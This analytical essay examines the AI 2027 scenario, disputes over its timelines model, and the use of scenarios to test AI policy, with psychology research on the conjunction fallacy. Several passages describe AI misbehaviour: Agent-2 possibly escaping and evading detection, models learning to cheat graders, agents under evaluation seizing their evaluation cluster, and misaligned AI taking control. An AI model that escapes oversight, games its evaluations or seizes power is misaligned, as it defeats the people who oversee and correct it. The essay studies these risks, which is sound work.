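Manuel, a forum user who reposted the opening of AI 2027, called it the best-researched account of a plausible AI disaster he knew of. AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, an invented American company that focuses on AI that can speed up AI research. In early 2026, OpenBrain's model Agent-1 helps the company make algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would without AI. In January 2027, Agent-2 triples the pace. The safety team finds that Agent-2, if it escaped and wanted to survive, might be able to break into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. China steals it the next month. Over the rest of 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything.

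The two endings diverge when the company finds evidence that its most advanced system is misaligned. In the race ending, the company continues for fear of losing to China, and AI eventually kills humanity. In the slowdown ending, it goes back to systems that people can monitor, and humanity survives, although a small committee ends up with enormous power.

Most of the story's speed comes from the link between automated coding and automated research. The story measures this with an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 1.5 means a company makes as much progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier accounts for the time experiments take to run, but it covers only better algorithms, which the story treats as the source of about half of AI progress, with the other half coming from more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its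 old rate, a multiplier of 3 therefore doubles the overall rate of progress, because (3 + 1) / 2 = 2.

The link assumes that coding is a large part of what holds research back, or that AI soon helps with the other parts too. Suppose coding takes up 40% of a research project, and choosing experiments and waiting for them to run takes up the rest. An AI that codes four times as fast would cut the project to 70% of its length, a speedup of about 1.4 times. Even instant coding would give only 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7. To reach 3, AI would also have to choose better experiments or learn more from each one. In the story, Agent-2 is almost as good an engineer as the best humans, but its judgement about which experiments to run only matches that of a scientist at OpenBrain's 25th percentile. If that isn't good enough, the plot has a serious weakness.

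If the assumption holds, each model helps its makers build the next one sooner, so progress speeds up until research reaches its limits. If ordinary research would reach them after 5 to 10 years, research at 100 times the speed would reach them after 18 to 36 days.

Two kinds of evidence would count against the link. The first is evidence that AI doesn't make programmers much faster. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial with early-2025 tools and found that open-source developers took longer when they could use AI. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that a later METR study found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of 4 times in April 2026, up from 1.25 times seven months earlier. People are poor judges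 of their own productivity, and staff at an AI company have reason to be optimistic, so the increase in these figures is more informative than the figures themselves.

Kokotajlo uses numbers like these to estimate when a company will have an "automated coder", AI so useful for coding that the company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. His median guesses are that AI now makes programmers 2 times as fast, that the speed-up minus 1 doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20 times. The speed-up minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. If the true speed-up today is only 1.2 times, the same calculation gives spring 2029.

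The second kind of evidence against the link would be coding that gets much faster while research does not, which is harder to observe from outside. The forecasters expect that doubling the speed of coding would speed up research by much less than a factor of two, because researchers would still have to wait for computing power. By November 2026 METR had reported that AI progress had doubled. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, covers an interview that raised the question of why revenue growth was slowing if progress had doubled. Customers can take a while to pay for better models, so slower revenue growth doesn't refute the finding, but the story's supporters would find it hard to explain a long gap between the two.

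The last link is from automated research to loss of control. In the story, OpenBrain trains its models to follow a written list of rules but cannot check whether the training worked, then relies on those models to build their successors. Christiano, whose 2019 failure story had no dates, now argues for this link with some urgency. In lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he says that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that when developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

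His main example is the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which agents that OpenAI was testing took over the cluster running their evaluation. Christiano thinks the agents followed almost the same course as a real takeover attempt, except that they didn't treat humans as obstacles or aim for complete control. Barak could answer that these exceptions are what he means by bounded misalignment. The attack makes it more believable that AI agents will break out of their limits to get a better score, but it doesn't show whether they would go on to take power, as the AI 2027 scenario requires.

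### Why the story is set in 2027

When AI 2027 came out, its authors thought AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. They explained in a note added in November 2025 that 2027 was their modal year at publication, meaning the single most likely one, and that their medians were somewhat later.

The most likely year and the median year can differ because AI cannot arrive before today but could take decades. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the cumulative probability doesn't pass 50% until 2029, so 2029 is the median.

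There was also a practical reason for the date. When the team began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median as well. New evidence and modelling moved it to 2028 before publication. The team considered setting the story a year later but decided that this would take a lot of work and change none of the lessons. That was reasonable, but it was bound to cause confusion, since few people who see a year in a title will take it for a mode.

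### The dispute over the timelines model

The supplement on timelines drew the most detailed criticism. In *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal examined both its text and its code. The writer had planned to ignore AI 2027 and wait for its predictions to fail, but wrote the critique when it kept spreading.

The simpler of the authors' two models starts from METR's "time horizon". An AI with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take a skilled human an hour. The authors began at 15 minutes, assumed that the horizon would first double in 4.5 months, and gave a little under half of their probability to a curve on which every later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If *t* is the number of months since the start, the horizon on that curve is

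15 minutes × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.58).

After 22.5 months this gives about 24 hours, and after 40.5 months about 950,000 hours. At 45 months it is infinite. Infinitely many doublings take a total of 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, so the starting point hardly matters. titotal points out that an AI that began with a horizon of one nanosecond would reach an infinite horizon on the same day. The forecast stops using the curve once the horizon is long enough for a superhuman coder, but titotal's objection still applies, because the forecast relies on an assumption about the curve's shape where a reader would expect it to rely on data.

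titotal found other problems:

- When run backwards, the model implied that AI progress in 2025 was about 66% faster than in 2022. One of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.
- A graph that the authors shared with the public did not come from the model. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, agreed that it was unrepresentative.
- METR's series had only 11 data points. titotal fitted two curves to them about equally well. One reached infinity by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months.

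titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story about which data points to trust. They put superhuman coding anywhere from less than a year away to never.

The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* concedes several of these points, and the project paid titotal $500. One coding error had made the median about nine months too early. After the project fixed everything that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had found and made a few improvements of its own, Lifland's median in this model moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

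They kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. They measure the horizon by how long tasks take humans. If AI one day beats humans at tasks of every length, its horizon is infinite by definition, and steady doubling can't reach that in a finite time. They also think that going from 1,000-year tasks to 2,000-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one minute to two. The first argument is sound if such an AI is possible, but it shows only that growth must speed up at some point. It doesn't show that the speedup began in 2025 or that 10% is the right figure, which are the choices titotal criticized.

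The deeper disagreement is about whether anyone should publish such a model. titotal objects to people making life decisions based on a "shoddy toy model" with an exciting story. The forecasters reply that people can't avoid betting on when AI will arrive. Someone who goes to law school without considering AI has in effect assumed that it won't upend the profession soon. The forecasters agree with titotal that plans should survive great uncertainty, but add that such plans must also work if AI comes early. A third party, in *Analyzing a Critique of the AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, was grateful for titotal's work but thought titotal demanded too close a fit to past data in several places.

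titotal has the better of the argument about the code. A model whose median moves by more than two years when its authors fix the mistakes cannot tell anyone which year to expect. But the team had used the model mainly as a check, and the order of events in the story, from coding to research to loss of control, does not depend on it. Readers who trusted the date because of the impressive graphs have more reason to change their minds than readers who found the sequence convincing.

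### Checking the story against events

The AI Futures Project checks whether the world is roughly following the path described in *AI 2027*, estimates how fast it is moving along that path, and adjusts its forecasts to match. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that the quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace and that most of the qualitative predictions were on track. The table shows some of the results, including two from the August 2026 update.

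| AI 2027's prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| 85% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate of $18 billion in late 2025 | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Valuations of $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October 2025 |
| Leading American company 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| Best Chinese models about six months behind in mid-2026 | About four months on one index |
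| China merges its AI projects into one national effort from mid-2026 | No sign of it |

The story's forecasts varied widely in accuracy. Scores on the coding test rose by 2.5 points, against a forecast of 13, while revenue ran slightly ahead of the forecast. The estimated effect of AI on research speed was also lower than predicted, mostly because the forecast's starting value was too high. The AI Futures Project explained to a reader that METR's trial had not yet come out when they wrote the story.

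The authors graded their own predictions, and they admit that some were easy. The passage on how companies train models to follow written rules, for example, was already true when they published it. The 65% also depends on how they averaged. When they counted each prediction equally instead of averaging by category, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figure because nearly half of the predictions were about computing power, which they considered less important.

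They later raised the estimate. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* puts the pace at roughly 70% to 90%, and Kokotajlo uses 75% for his own forecast. At 75%, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. Part of the increase may come from the choice of measures, because they had dropped the old predictions for mid-2025 benchmarks, including the coding test on which they had done badly. They thought the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well, but the next one, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate. Their largest measured error was in predicting how prominent AI would become in the public mind. The survey they used to track this showed no progress, though they suspect it was a poor choice.

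A single figure for pace also makes sense only if the world is on the story's path. That is a reasonable assumption for revenue or test scores, but not for China's national AI project, which may be late or may never happen. If China acts differently than it does in the story, the race that drives OpenBrain's decisions will be different too, and adjusting the speed can't account for that.

The team's forecasts moved later during 2025 and have since moved earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, because AI had improved at long coding tasks faster than he expected. The team issued another update after METR's report in the autumn. Mowshowitz disagreed with it in *Quickly, There's No Time* and put the chance of a superintelligence that can fully automate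 AI research in 2027 at a little under 50%, which implies that the team put it higher. If one does arrive in 2027, that will count in favour of the team's judgement, but it will not vindicate the original timelines model, which gave a similar date partly because of its mistakes.

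## Using stories to test policies

A reader who rejects the dates in AI 2027 can still use the story to test a policy by adding the policy to it, working out how the companies and governments would respond, and checking whether the ending changes. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* challenges everyone with a plan for advanced AI to do something similar, by writing a plausible scenario in which the plan makes the world better. It predicts that many proposals will fail this scrutiny.

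### What happens next, and who would cheat

At each step of the story, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. In an equilibrium, every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing and the limits it faces. If a company could gain by breaking a rule but doesn't, the writer has to explain why or rewrite the step.

Asking what happens next reveals that some proposals have little content. Suppose a politician calls for the democratic, multinational development of AGI. To write a scenario in which this happens, she must decide which countries take part, who owns the computers and what happens when members disagree. If she has no idea, her proposal was an "applause light", an appeal to values that nobody opposes.

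Retraining programmes are a less obvious case. They made sense after earlier waves of automation because people could move into jobs that machines could not do. In a scenario where AI does all knowledge work, displaced workers move to manual jobs or jobs where customers want a human. The writer has to estimate how many such jobs exist and how soon AI researchers will automate the manual ones too. The essay treats "beat China" the same way, quoting the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China access, or just enjoy the growth until China caught up.

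Asking about equilibrium reveals plans that work only because somebody ignores their own interests. For example, countries that sign a treaty on AI safety would otherwise be racing, so they have reason to look for ways around it. One reader of the essay objected that governments often don't act rationally, citing Donald Trump's tariffs and export controls. The AI Futures Project partly anticipates this in a footnote, which allows for ignorance and coordination failures if the writer makes them explicit. That is reasonable for mistakes a writer can foresee, but if a plan depends on one president's whims, the writer can reach almost any ending by choosing what the president does.

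### Liability law inside AI 2027

AI 2027 can be used to test a law that makes the developers of the most advanced AI pay for any harm their systems cause, even if they were careful. Suppose Congress passes this law in 2026. Later in the story, OpenBrain is using Agent-4 internally to do research 50 times as fast. The company doesn't know whether Agent-4 is aligned, and its Chinese competitor DeepCent is only two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it continues, but shutting Agent-4 down would slow its research to a crawl and give DeepCent the lead. The law may have prevented some risky public releases earlier, but the AI Futures Project sees no role for it in what happens next.

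The law is so weak at this point because liability deters a company by making it expect to pay for damage, and no company can pay more than it owns. Suppose OpenBrain is worth $1 trillion and continuing to run Agent-4 has a 10% chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster. The expected damage is $10 trillion, but OpenBrain can expect to pay at most 10% of $1 trillion, or $100 billion. If shutting down Agent-4 would cost $300 billion, OpenBrain will keep running it. If the disaster would also destroy the courts, the company expects to pay nothing.

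In a different story, the same law could do much more. Barak's "hot mess" includes a terrorist attack that does serious but limited damage. The courts still work afterwards and the victims can sue, so a company that expected this would have a reason to watch its customers more closely. The law might then prevent the attack, and with it the government panic that leads to the rest of the story. The AI Futures Project welcomes replies of this kind because people can then argue about which future is more plausible. It objects instead to people who expect a race and misaligned AI but still suggest liability.

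A law can also be worth passing even if it isn't enough on its own. To test such a measure, the essay suggests writing down the future you expect by default and adding the measure to it. If the ending stays the same, the essay suggests looking for a version in which the measure matters, then asking how likely that version is and how much you had to contort the story to get there. A legislator who tested liability this way might decide to require insurance, or to fine companies for near misses, so that they pay before a disaster. She might also notice that courts can't punish near misses they don't know about, and that nobody outside OpenBrain knows what Agent-4 is doing.

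### A pause that needed verification first

The AI Futures Project also tested a plan of its own in *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The project describes the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on Astral Codex Ten, calls it a wish list.

While drafting the story, the team wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI that could code better than any human. But each government would gain by secretly continuing while the other stopped, and both know it, so neither can safely stop unless it can check what the other's computers are doing. Much of the technology for checking did not exist, so the team added a crash programme, "Operation Warp Speed for Verification", earlier in the story. They say this also changed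 their real-world policy priorities.

This is the essay's best example, because the authors found a fault in a plan they liked. Anyone who had worked on arms control could have told them that a treaty needs inspection. But writing the story also made them put events in order, which showed them that work on verification must start well before the pause.

Barak thinks verifying a pause could be very hard. Inspectors may struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, and a country might disguise training a new model as ordinary use of an old one. He also warns that very intrusive inspection could concentrate power. He still wants more research on verification and thinks a verified pause should be one of the options.

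Even perfect verification would not give either government a reason to sign. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, points out that the plan offers China access to algorithms and time for its companies to catch up. He thinks these are the concessions Washington is least likely to accept, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. If he is right, the story is not in equilibrium, because at least one government would have reason to refuse the deal. One could answer that a government that seriously feared losing control of AI would see its interests differently, but then the plan depends on governments developing that fear in time. One reader thought the scenario had missed another possibility, that the US government might simply take over the AI companies.

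Such objections are easier to make when a plan is this specific. Algorism, which thinks the plan's weakest part is conduct, not technology, praises the team for writing out what it would do year by year and inviting people to find the flaws. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is specific in a different way, because it includes the full text of a treaty. The paper admits that the agreement would give up the American lead, might leak sensitive information through inspections and would be costly for industry and financial markets. The treaty text sets out what each country must do, but someone has to write the story to find out whether a country would still be doing it five years later.

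### What a plan gains by passing

The AI Futures Project acknowledges four drawbacks of scenario scrutiny. A scenario follows a single path and leaves out probabilities, because nobody wants to read that "with 38% probability" the United States nationalizes AGI. Readers therefore can't tell which steps the authors are sure of or which ones the plan depends on. A scenario also takes a busy official longer to read than a list of principles. Writing one can make the author more confident while she is still confused about the parts she skipped. The biggest risk may be that she becomes too attached to one scenario, when even her best guess about the future is unlikely to come true.

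The project therefore treats the test as necessary but not sufficient. It compares a policy proposal to a bid for a construction contract. Submitting a blueprint, a cost estimate and structural calculations doesn't earn a builder the contract, but the client can reasonably reject a bid without them.

Even "necessary" is a little strong, because a writer may miss a plausible route to success through lack of knowledge or imagination. Plans that pass are a bigger problem, because the person who writes the scenario usually supports the plan and also decides what everyone else does. Tabletop exercises reduce this problem by having other people play the rivals. An easier remedy is to give the draft to an opponent of the plan and let him write the next step.

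### Restricting access or spreading it

A policy that works in one story can do harm in another. Barak's main example is access to powerful AI. A government can restrict the best models to trusted users, limit openly available models and keep research secret. Fewer people can then use AI for an attack, but the trusted few gain power over everyone else. Spreading AI widely lets citizens and rival companies keep up with the powerful, but it lets terrorists keep up too. Barak doubts that either extreme would turn out well, though he worries particularly about concentration of power.

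Barak would keep the best models widely available and monitor how people use them. He imagines a North Korean intelligence officer considering using an American model for something illicit. The officer might as well try if the worst the model can do is refuse, but he may not if he fears that someone will detect him and uncover the whole plan. To protect privacy, Barak would have AI monitors read the data under clear rules about what they may report, with strict limits on storage and no human access.

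Some people think safety measures are too weak for this, and would keep the most powerful models for national security and for research inside AI companies. Barak replies that those are the riskiest uses, and that failures in closed settings are easier to miss. If a model is reliable enough to train its own successor, he says, its developer should be able to make it safe for the public too. A sceptic could reply that the model isn't reliable enough for either use. Monitoring also works only while the developer runs the model on its own computers, not once people have downloaded it. Barak also has a possible conflict of interest, since he works for a company that sells this kind of access.

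An example with invented numbers shows how to compare the three policies. Suppose there are only two possible futures, one in which the main danger is misuse and one in which it is concentration of power. Each policy gets a harm score in each future, from 0 (no harm) to 100 (catastrophe).

| Policy | Harm in misuse scenario | Harm in concentration scenario | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access | 10 | 70 | 55 |
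| Distribute widely | 80 | 15 | 70 |
| Monitored wide access | 30 | 30 | 20 |

Let *p* be the probability of the misuse scenario. The expected harm of each policy is

- restrict: 10*p* + 70(1 − *p*) = 70 − 60*p*
- distribute: 80*p* + 15(1 − *p*) = 15 + 65*p*
- monitored access: 30.

Monitored access beats restriction when *p* is below 40/60, or about 0.67, and it beats wide distribution when *p* is above 15/65, or about 0.23. Between those values, monitored access has the lowest expected harm. An official who thinks the misuse scenario is 30% likely and a colleague who thinks it is 60% likely should therefore choose the same policy.

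Regret is the harm a policy does in a scenario minus the harm done by the best policy for that scenario. In the misuse scenario the best policy is restriction, with a harm of 10, so wide distribution has a regret of 70 and monitored access a regret of 20. In the concentration scenario the best policy is distribution, with a harm of 15, so restriction has a regret of 55 and monitored access a regret of 15. Monitored access has the smallest maximum regret, at 20. An official can calculate this without assigning a probability to either scenario.

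But ignoring probabilities can lead to a bad choice. Suppose monitoring works less well than hoped, and monitored access scores 45 in both scenarios. Restriction and distribution have the same expected harm, 43.6, when *p* is 0.44, and at any other value of *p* one of them falls below 43.6. Monitored access is therefore never the best choice by expected harm. Yet its maximum regret is 35, the smallest of the three, so an official who looks only at regret would still choose it. The case for monitored access therefore depends on how well the monitoring works, which the table doesn't show.

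### Shell and the oil shock

Comparing several futures is much older than scenario scrutiny. In scenario planning, an organisation writes several different futures and prepares for all of them, instead of testing one plan in one story. Its best-known user is the oil company Shell. In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985) describes how he and his colleague Edward Newland developed the method there.

In 1965 Shell introduced a system for planning six years ahead, based on the assumption that existing trends would continue. Longer-range studies then suggested that oil buyers would lose their bargaining power to sellers, and Shell looked for another way to plan. Wack, who worked for Shell's French company, borrowed the idea of scenarios from the American strategist Herman Kahn. His team built four scenarios from two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would open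 up its oil market. Managers could do nothing with these, and Wack sums up their usual reaction to such scenarios as "So what!" Shell's first company-wide set was better researched but no more useful.

His team made progress when it asked what each country wanted. Iran's reserves would eventually start to shrink, so Iran would want higher prices and perhaps lower production. Saudi Arabia would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. No producer had both large reserves and a need to spend all the money those reserves could bring in. The team concluded that a disruption was coming but could not tell when. They had asked whether the oil market was in equilibrium, and about fifty years later the AI Futures Project recommended asking the same question about AI.

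Most managers still planned to drill, build refineries and order tankers, and didn't know they needed to defend that plan. In 1972 the team tested it by writing a scenario in which it would work. The scenario required what Wack called three miracles. First, exploration had to succeed everywhere at once, although Shell's own staff gave each oil region only a 30% chance. If there were three regions with independent chances, the probability of success in all of them would be 0.3³, or about 3%. Second, producers had to use up their oil to suit their customers. Third, there could be no war, accident or sudden rise in demand, because there would be no spare capacity to deal with one.

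The presentation impressed top management, but in the following months no more than a third of Shell's important decision centres acted on it. For 1973 the team added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. These delays matched the roughly 5 years a new oil facility took to start operating and the roughly 15 it took to pay for itself. Shell used the phantoms to measure how much it would regret preparing for a shock that did not arrive on time.

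Shell's 1972 scenarios placed the disruption in 1975, but it came in October 1973 with the oil embargo, which Wack says convinced any managers who still had doubts. Shell foresaw the shock but got the date wrong, much as Kokotajlo's team hopes to have done with AI. According to a 2013 Harvard Business Review retrospective, Shell's scenario planning was never really about predicting the future. Wack came to judge scenarios by whether they changed how managers saw the world. He opens his second 1985 article with a futurist who had presented six scenarios and asked for his opinion. Wack called them beautifully written and, when pressed, "impenetrable".

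Wack praises planning that he ran himself, and one company's success is weak evidence for a method. His account is more believable because he includes the failures. It also suggests that a careful scenario may change very little until events begin to confirm it, which is worrying if nobody can recover from the event.

### Five futures for AI, with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, wrote *The future of AI* for policymakers who want to test their AI policies against several futures. It has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios differ mainly in whether AI research speeds itself up or progress stays gradual, and in whether one dominant actor or many competitors develop the most advanced AI.

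CFG started with 25 factors that could affect important decisions and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether anyone has found a reliable way to align very capable AI. These questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The team discarded combinations it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, grouped the rest into about ten stories, and revised them with 20 outside experts between 2024 and April 2025.

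Every project of this kind has to shrink the list of possible combinations of factors. The research group Convergence Analysis describes a study of EU competition law with 486 combinations and a study of AI risk with more than 15 million. The first study avoided the problem by examining most factors separately, but a policy's value can depend on how they combine. For example, most people worried about AI would prefer AGI to arrive in 20 years rather than five, but if alignment turned out to be easy, they might prefer to have its benefits sooner.

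Two of CFG's endings show both sides of the argument over access. In "Decentralised mayhem", an American company releases a powerful model for anyone to download, with safeguards meant to resist tampering. In December 2027 a group of researchers gets past them, and criminals use the altered models to attack shops, transport networks and local governments. In "Silicon blackmail", a few companies control AI so completely that even governments can't challenge them. In the scenario with this ending, the United States moves to restrict open models after a series of deepfake crises, and investors demand closed systems.

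So one danger can lead to the other, because governments respond to misuse by restricting access. The harm table leaves this out by keeping *p* the same whatever the government does. At *p* = 0.8, restriction looks better than monitored access, with an expected harm of 22 compared with 30. But if restricting access lowered *p* to 0.5 by making concentration of power more likely, its expected harm would rise to 40, making it worse than monitored access.

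CFG also left out futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, although it did not consider them unlikely. It thought misuse was more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. But a minister who uses the set to decide whether to allow such models will see what can go wrong and not the outcome that supporters of open models expect. The choice of scenarios can therefore determine the minister's decision before anyone has tested a policy.

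The team decided against assigning probabilities to the scenarios because it wanted readers to take every future seriously. Readers can still look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret, but to compare expected harms they need to supply at least rough probabilities themselves.

### What the EU's Code of Practice requires

The European Union also asks some AI companies to write scenarios. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies may show compliance in other ways, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission can enforce the rules. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the Code's chapter on safety and security the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects the most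 advanced developers to test and secure their models. The experts who led its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the part of the Act it covers.

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a company that signs it to identify the "systemic risks" of its model, which are large-scale risks specific to the most advanced AI. For each risk, the company must develop "appropriate systemic risk scenarios", and it decides how many are appropriate and how detailed they should be. It then uses these scenarios to model the risk, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It may proceed with the AI model only if it judges the risks acceptable, and it must complete the whole process at least once before putting the model on the market.

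This goes further than CFG's study in that a company has to estimate probabilities. But the estimate can be as loose as "moderate", so a company can comply without giving a number that anyone could later check. The scenarios may also have little effect on the decision. A company normally judges whether a risk is acceptable by sorting its models into tiers, which it must define by what a model can do. It has to take the scenarios into account, but the Code does not specify how much weight to give them.

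The Code also requires less than scenario scrutiny does. A company must describe how its model could cause harm, but it does not have to write a story in which its safeguards work while competitors and attackers follow their own incentives. If the company finds a risk unacceptable, the Code lists restricting access to the model as one remedy. The company must then reassess the risks, and it could discover that the restriction has put too much power in too few hands. It will look for this only if it counts concentration of power among its model's risks.

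## Why added detail makes a story less probable and more convincing

A company that follows the EU's Code writes scenarios of harm and then estimates how likely the harm is. Writing the scenarios first can raise the estimate even if they contain no new evidence. Each uncertain detail added to a story makes it less likely to come true but often makes readers more willing to believe it.

### One story and many routes

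The conjunction rule of probability is that two events together are never more likely than either one alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B).

Every future in which A and B both happen is also a future in which B happens, so A and B together can't be more probable than B alone, even if A causes B. The probability of a longer story is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each one given that the earlier steps have happened. If each of ten steps is 90% likely given the earlier ones, the whole story is about 35% likely (0.9¹⁰). With twenty such steps, it is about 12% likely. A reader can therefore find every step plausible even though the story as a whole probably won't happen.

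Critics can misuse this calculation too, by dividing a story into fifty steps and calling each one 90% likely, which makes the whole story about half a percent likely. Dividing a step in two doesn't make it less likely, so a 90% step has to become two steps of about 95%. Critics also go wrong if they judge each step without assuming that the earlier ones have happened. In Karnofsky's story, AI systems end up running much of the economy, which might seem reckless and unlikely today but is much more plausible after a long period in which their visible failures have become rare.

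A disaster can also happen in more than one way. If there are five independent routes to disaster, each with a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The 35% is the chance that one story comes true in full, while the 23% is the chance of disaster by any of the five routes. Showing that AI 2027 is very unlikely to happen as written therefore shows little about the danger. Similarly, a city needs ambulances even though it is very unlikely that a red van will hit a cyclist at a particular junction next Tuesday.

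If the routes are not independent, the chance of at least one can range from 5%, if all five always occur together, to 25%, if no two can occur together. Suppose the routes share a cause, a reckless race between AI companies, which has a 25% chance of happening. If the race gives each route an independent 20% chance, and no route is possible without it, each route still has a 5% chance overall, but the chance of at least one is 25% × (1 − 0.8⁵), or about 17%. Preventing the race would remove the danger from all five, whereas independent routes would have to be blocked one by one.

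Barak warns that a remedy for one danger can also worsen another. Suppose restricting access to AI cut the chance of catastrophic misuse from 5% to 2% but raised the chance of concentrated power from 5% to 10%. Someone who looked only at misuse would count the policy as a success, but the total risk, which includes other dangers, would rise from about 23% to about 24%.

### How a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

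Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people obey the conjunction rule. In their best-known problem, Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. A large majority of participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. When Tversky and Kahneman described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule. The extra detail had seemed probable because it fitted her original description.

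A detail in a story about the future can fit because it explains the outcome. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the probability of several events in 1983. Some students judged an outcome alone, and others judged the same outcome together with a possible cause. That July the researchers ran a similar test at a forecasting congress in Istanbul with 115 participants, most of them professional analysts. The table gives the average estimates (geometric means).

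| Who judged | Outcome in 1983 | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome and cause together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | A Soviet invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

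The forecasters thus rated an invasion followed by a diplomatic break as more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted himself. People who read a failure story are in the same position, because they have no shorter version to compare it with.

Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are to happen. A forecaster might think that an invasion of Poland would quite probably lead to a diplomatic break. This raises his estimate for the whole story, even though he thinks the invasion itself is unlikely. Readers of AI 2027 could make the same mistake if they agree that a company two months ahead of China would take risks, but forget to ask how likely a two-month lead is.

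Adding a motive can also make an act seem more likely. In another problem, the police are investigating a businessman, Mr. P., who once went to court for smuggling. Of the students who read that he "killed one of his employees", only 23% ranked this as more likely than his being a drug addict. When the statement added that he did it to stop the employee from talking to the police, 50% did. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to have this effect if it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and is not the first thing people would think of. Writers of good failure stories look for this kind of detail. For example, the employee who misreads the chart in Karnofsky's story makes a mistake that is easy to understand once described.

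To check whether participants had merely taken "probable" to mean something like "believable", the researchers let students bet on the rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. A student won $25 if the sequence she chose appeared among 20 rolls. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose a six-roll sequence over a five-roll sequence contained in it. The longer sequence had a more typical share of greens, but it could never win unless the shorter one did too.

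Tversky and Kahneman designed the problems to produce this error, so the experiments don't measure how often people make it in ordinary life. They also don't show which group of forecasters was closer to the truth. The two averages are inconsistent, but the forecasters who saw only the diplomatic break may have set its probability too low because no cause came to mind.

### Imagining an event, then predicting it

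A story may make an event seem more likely even without explaining what would cause it. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978) asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought he was more likely to win than students who imagined Ford winning did. Asking some students to explain the imagined result as well made no further difference. Carroll concluded that an event seems more likely once it is easier to imagine.

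His second experiment shows a limit to the effect. He asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for the previous year's college football champion. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but the two groups did not differ in the win-loss records they predicted. Perhaps fans know roughly how many games a good team wins but have a much vaguer idea of which teams get invited. If so, a story about AI failure should affect readers more than a story about football would, because there is no record of past AI takeovers to consult.

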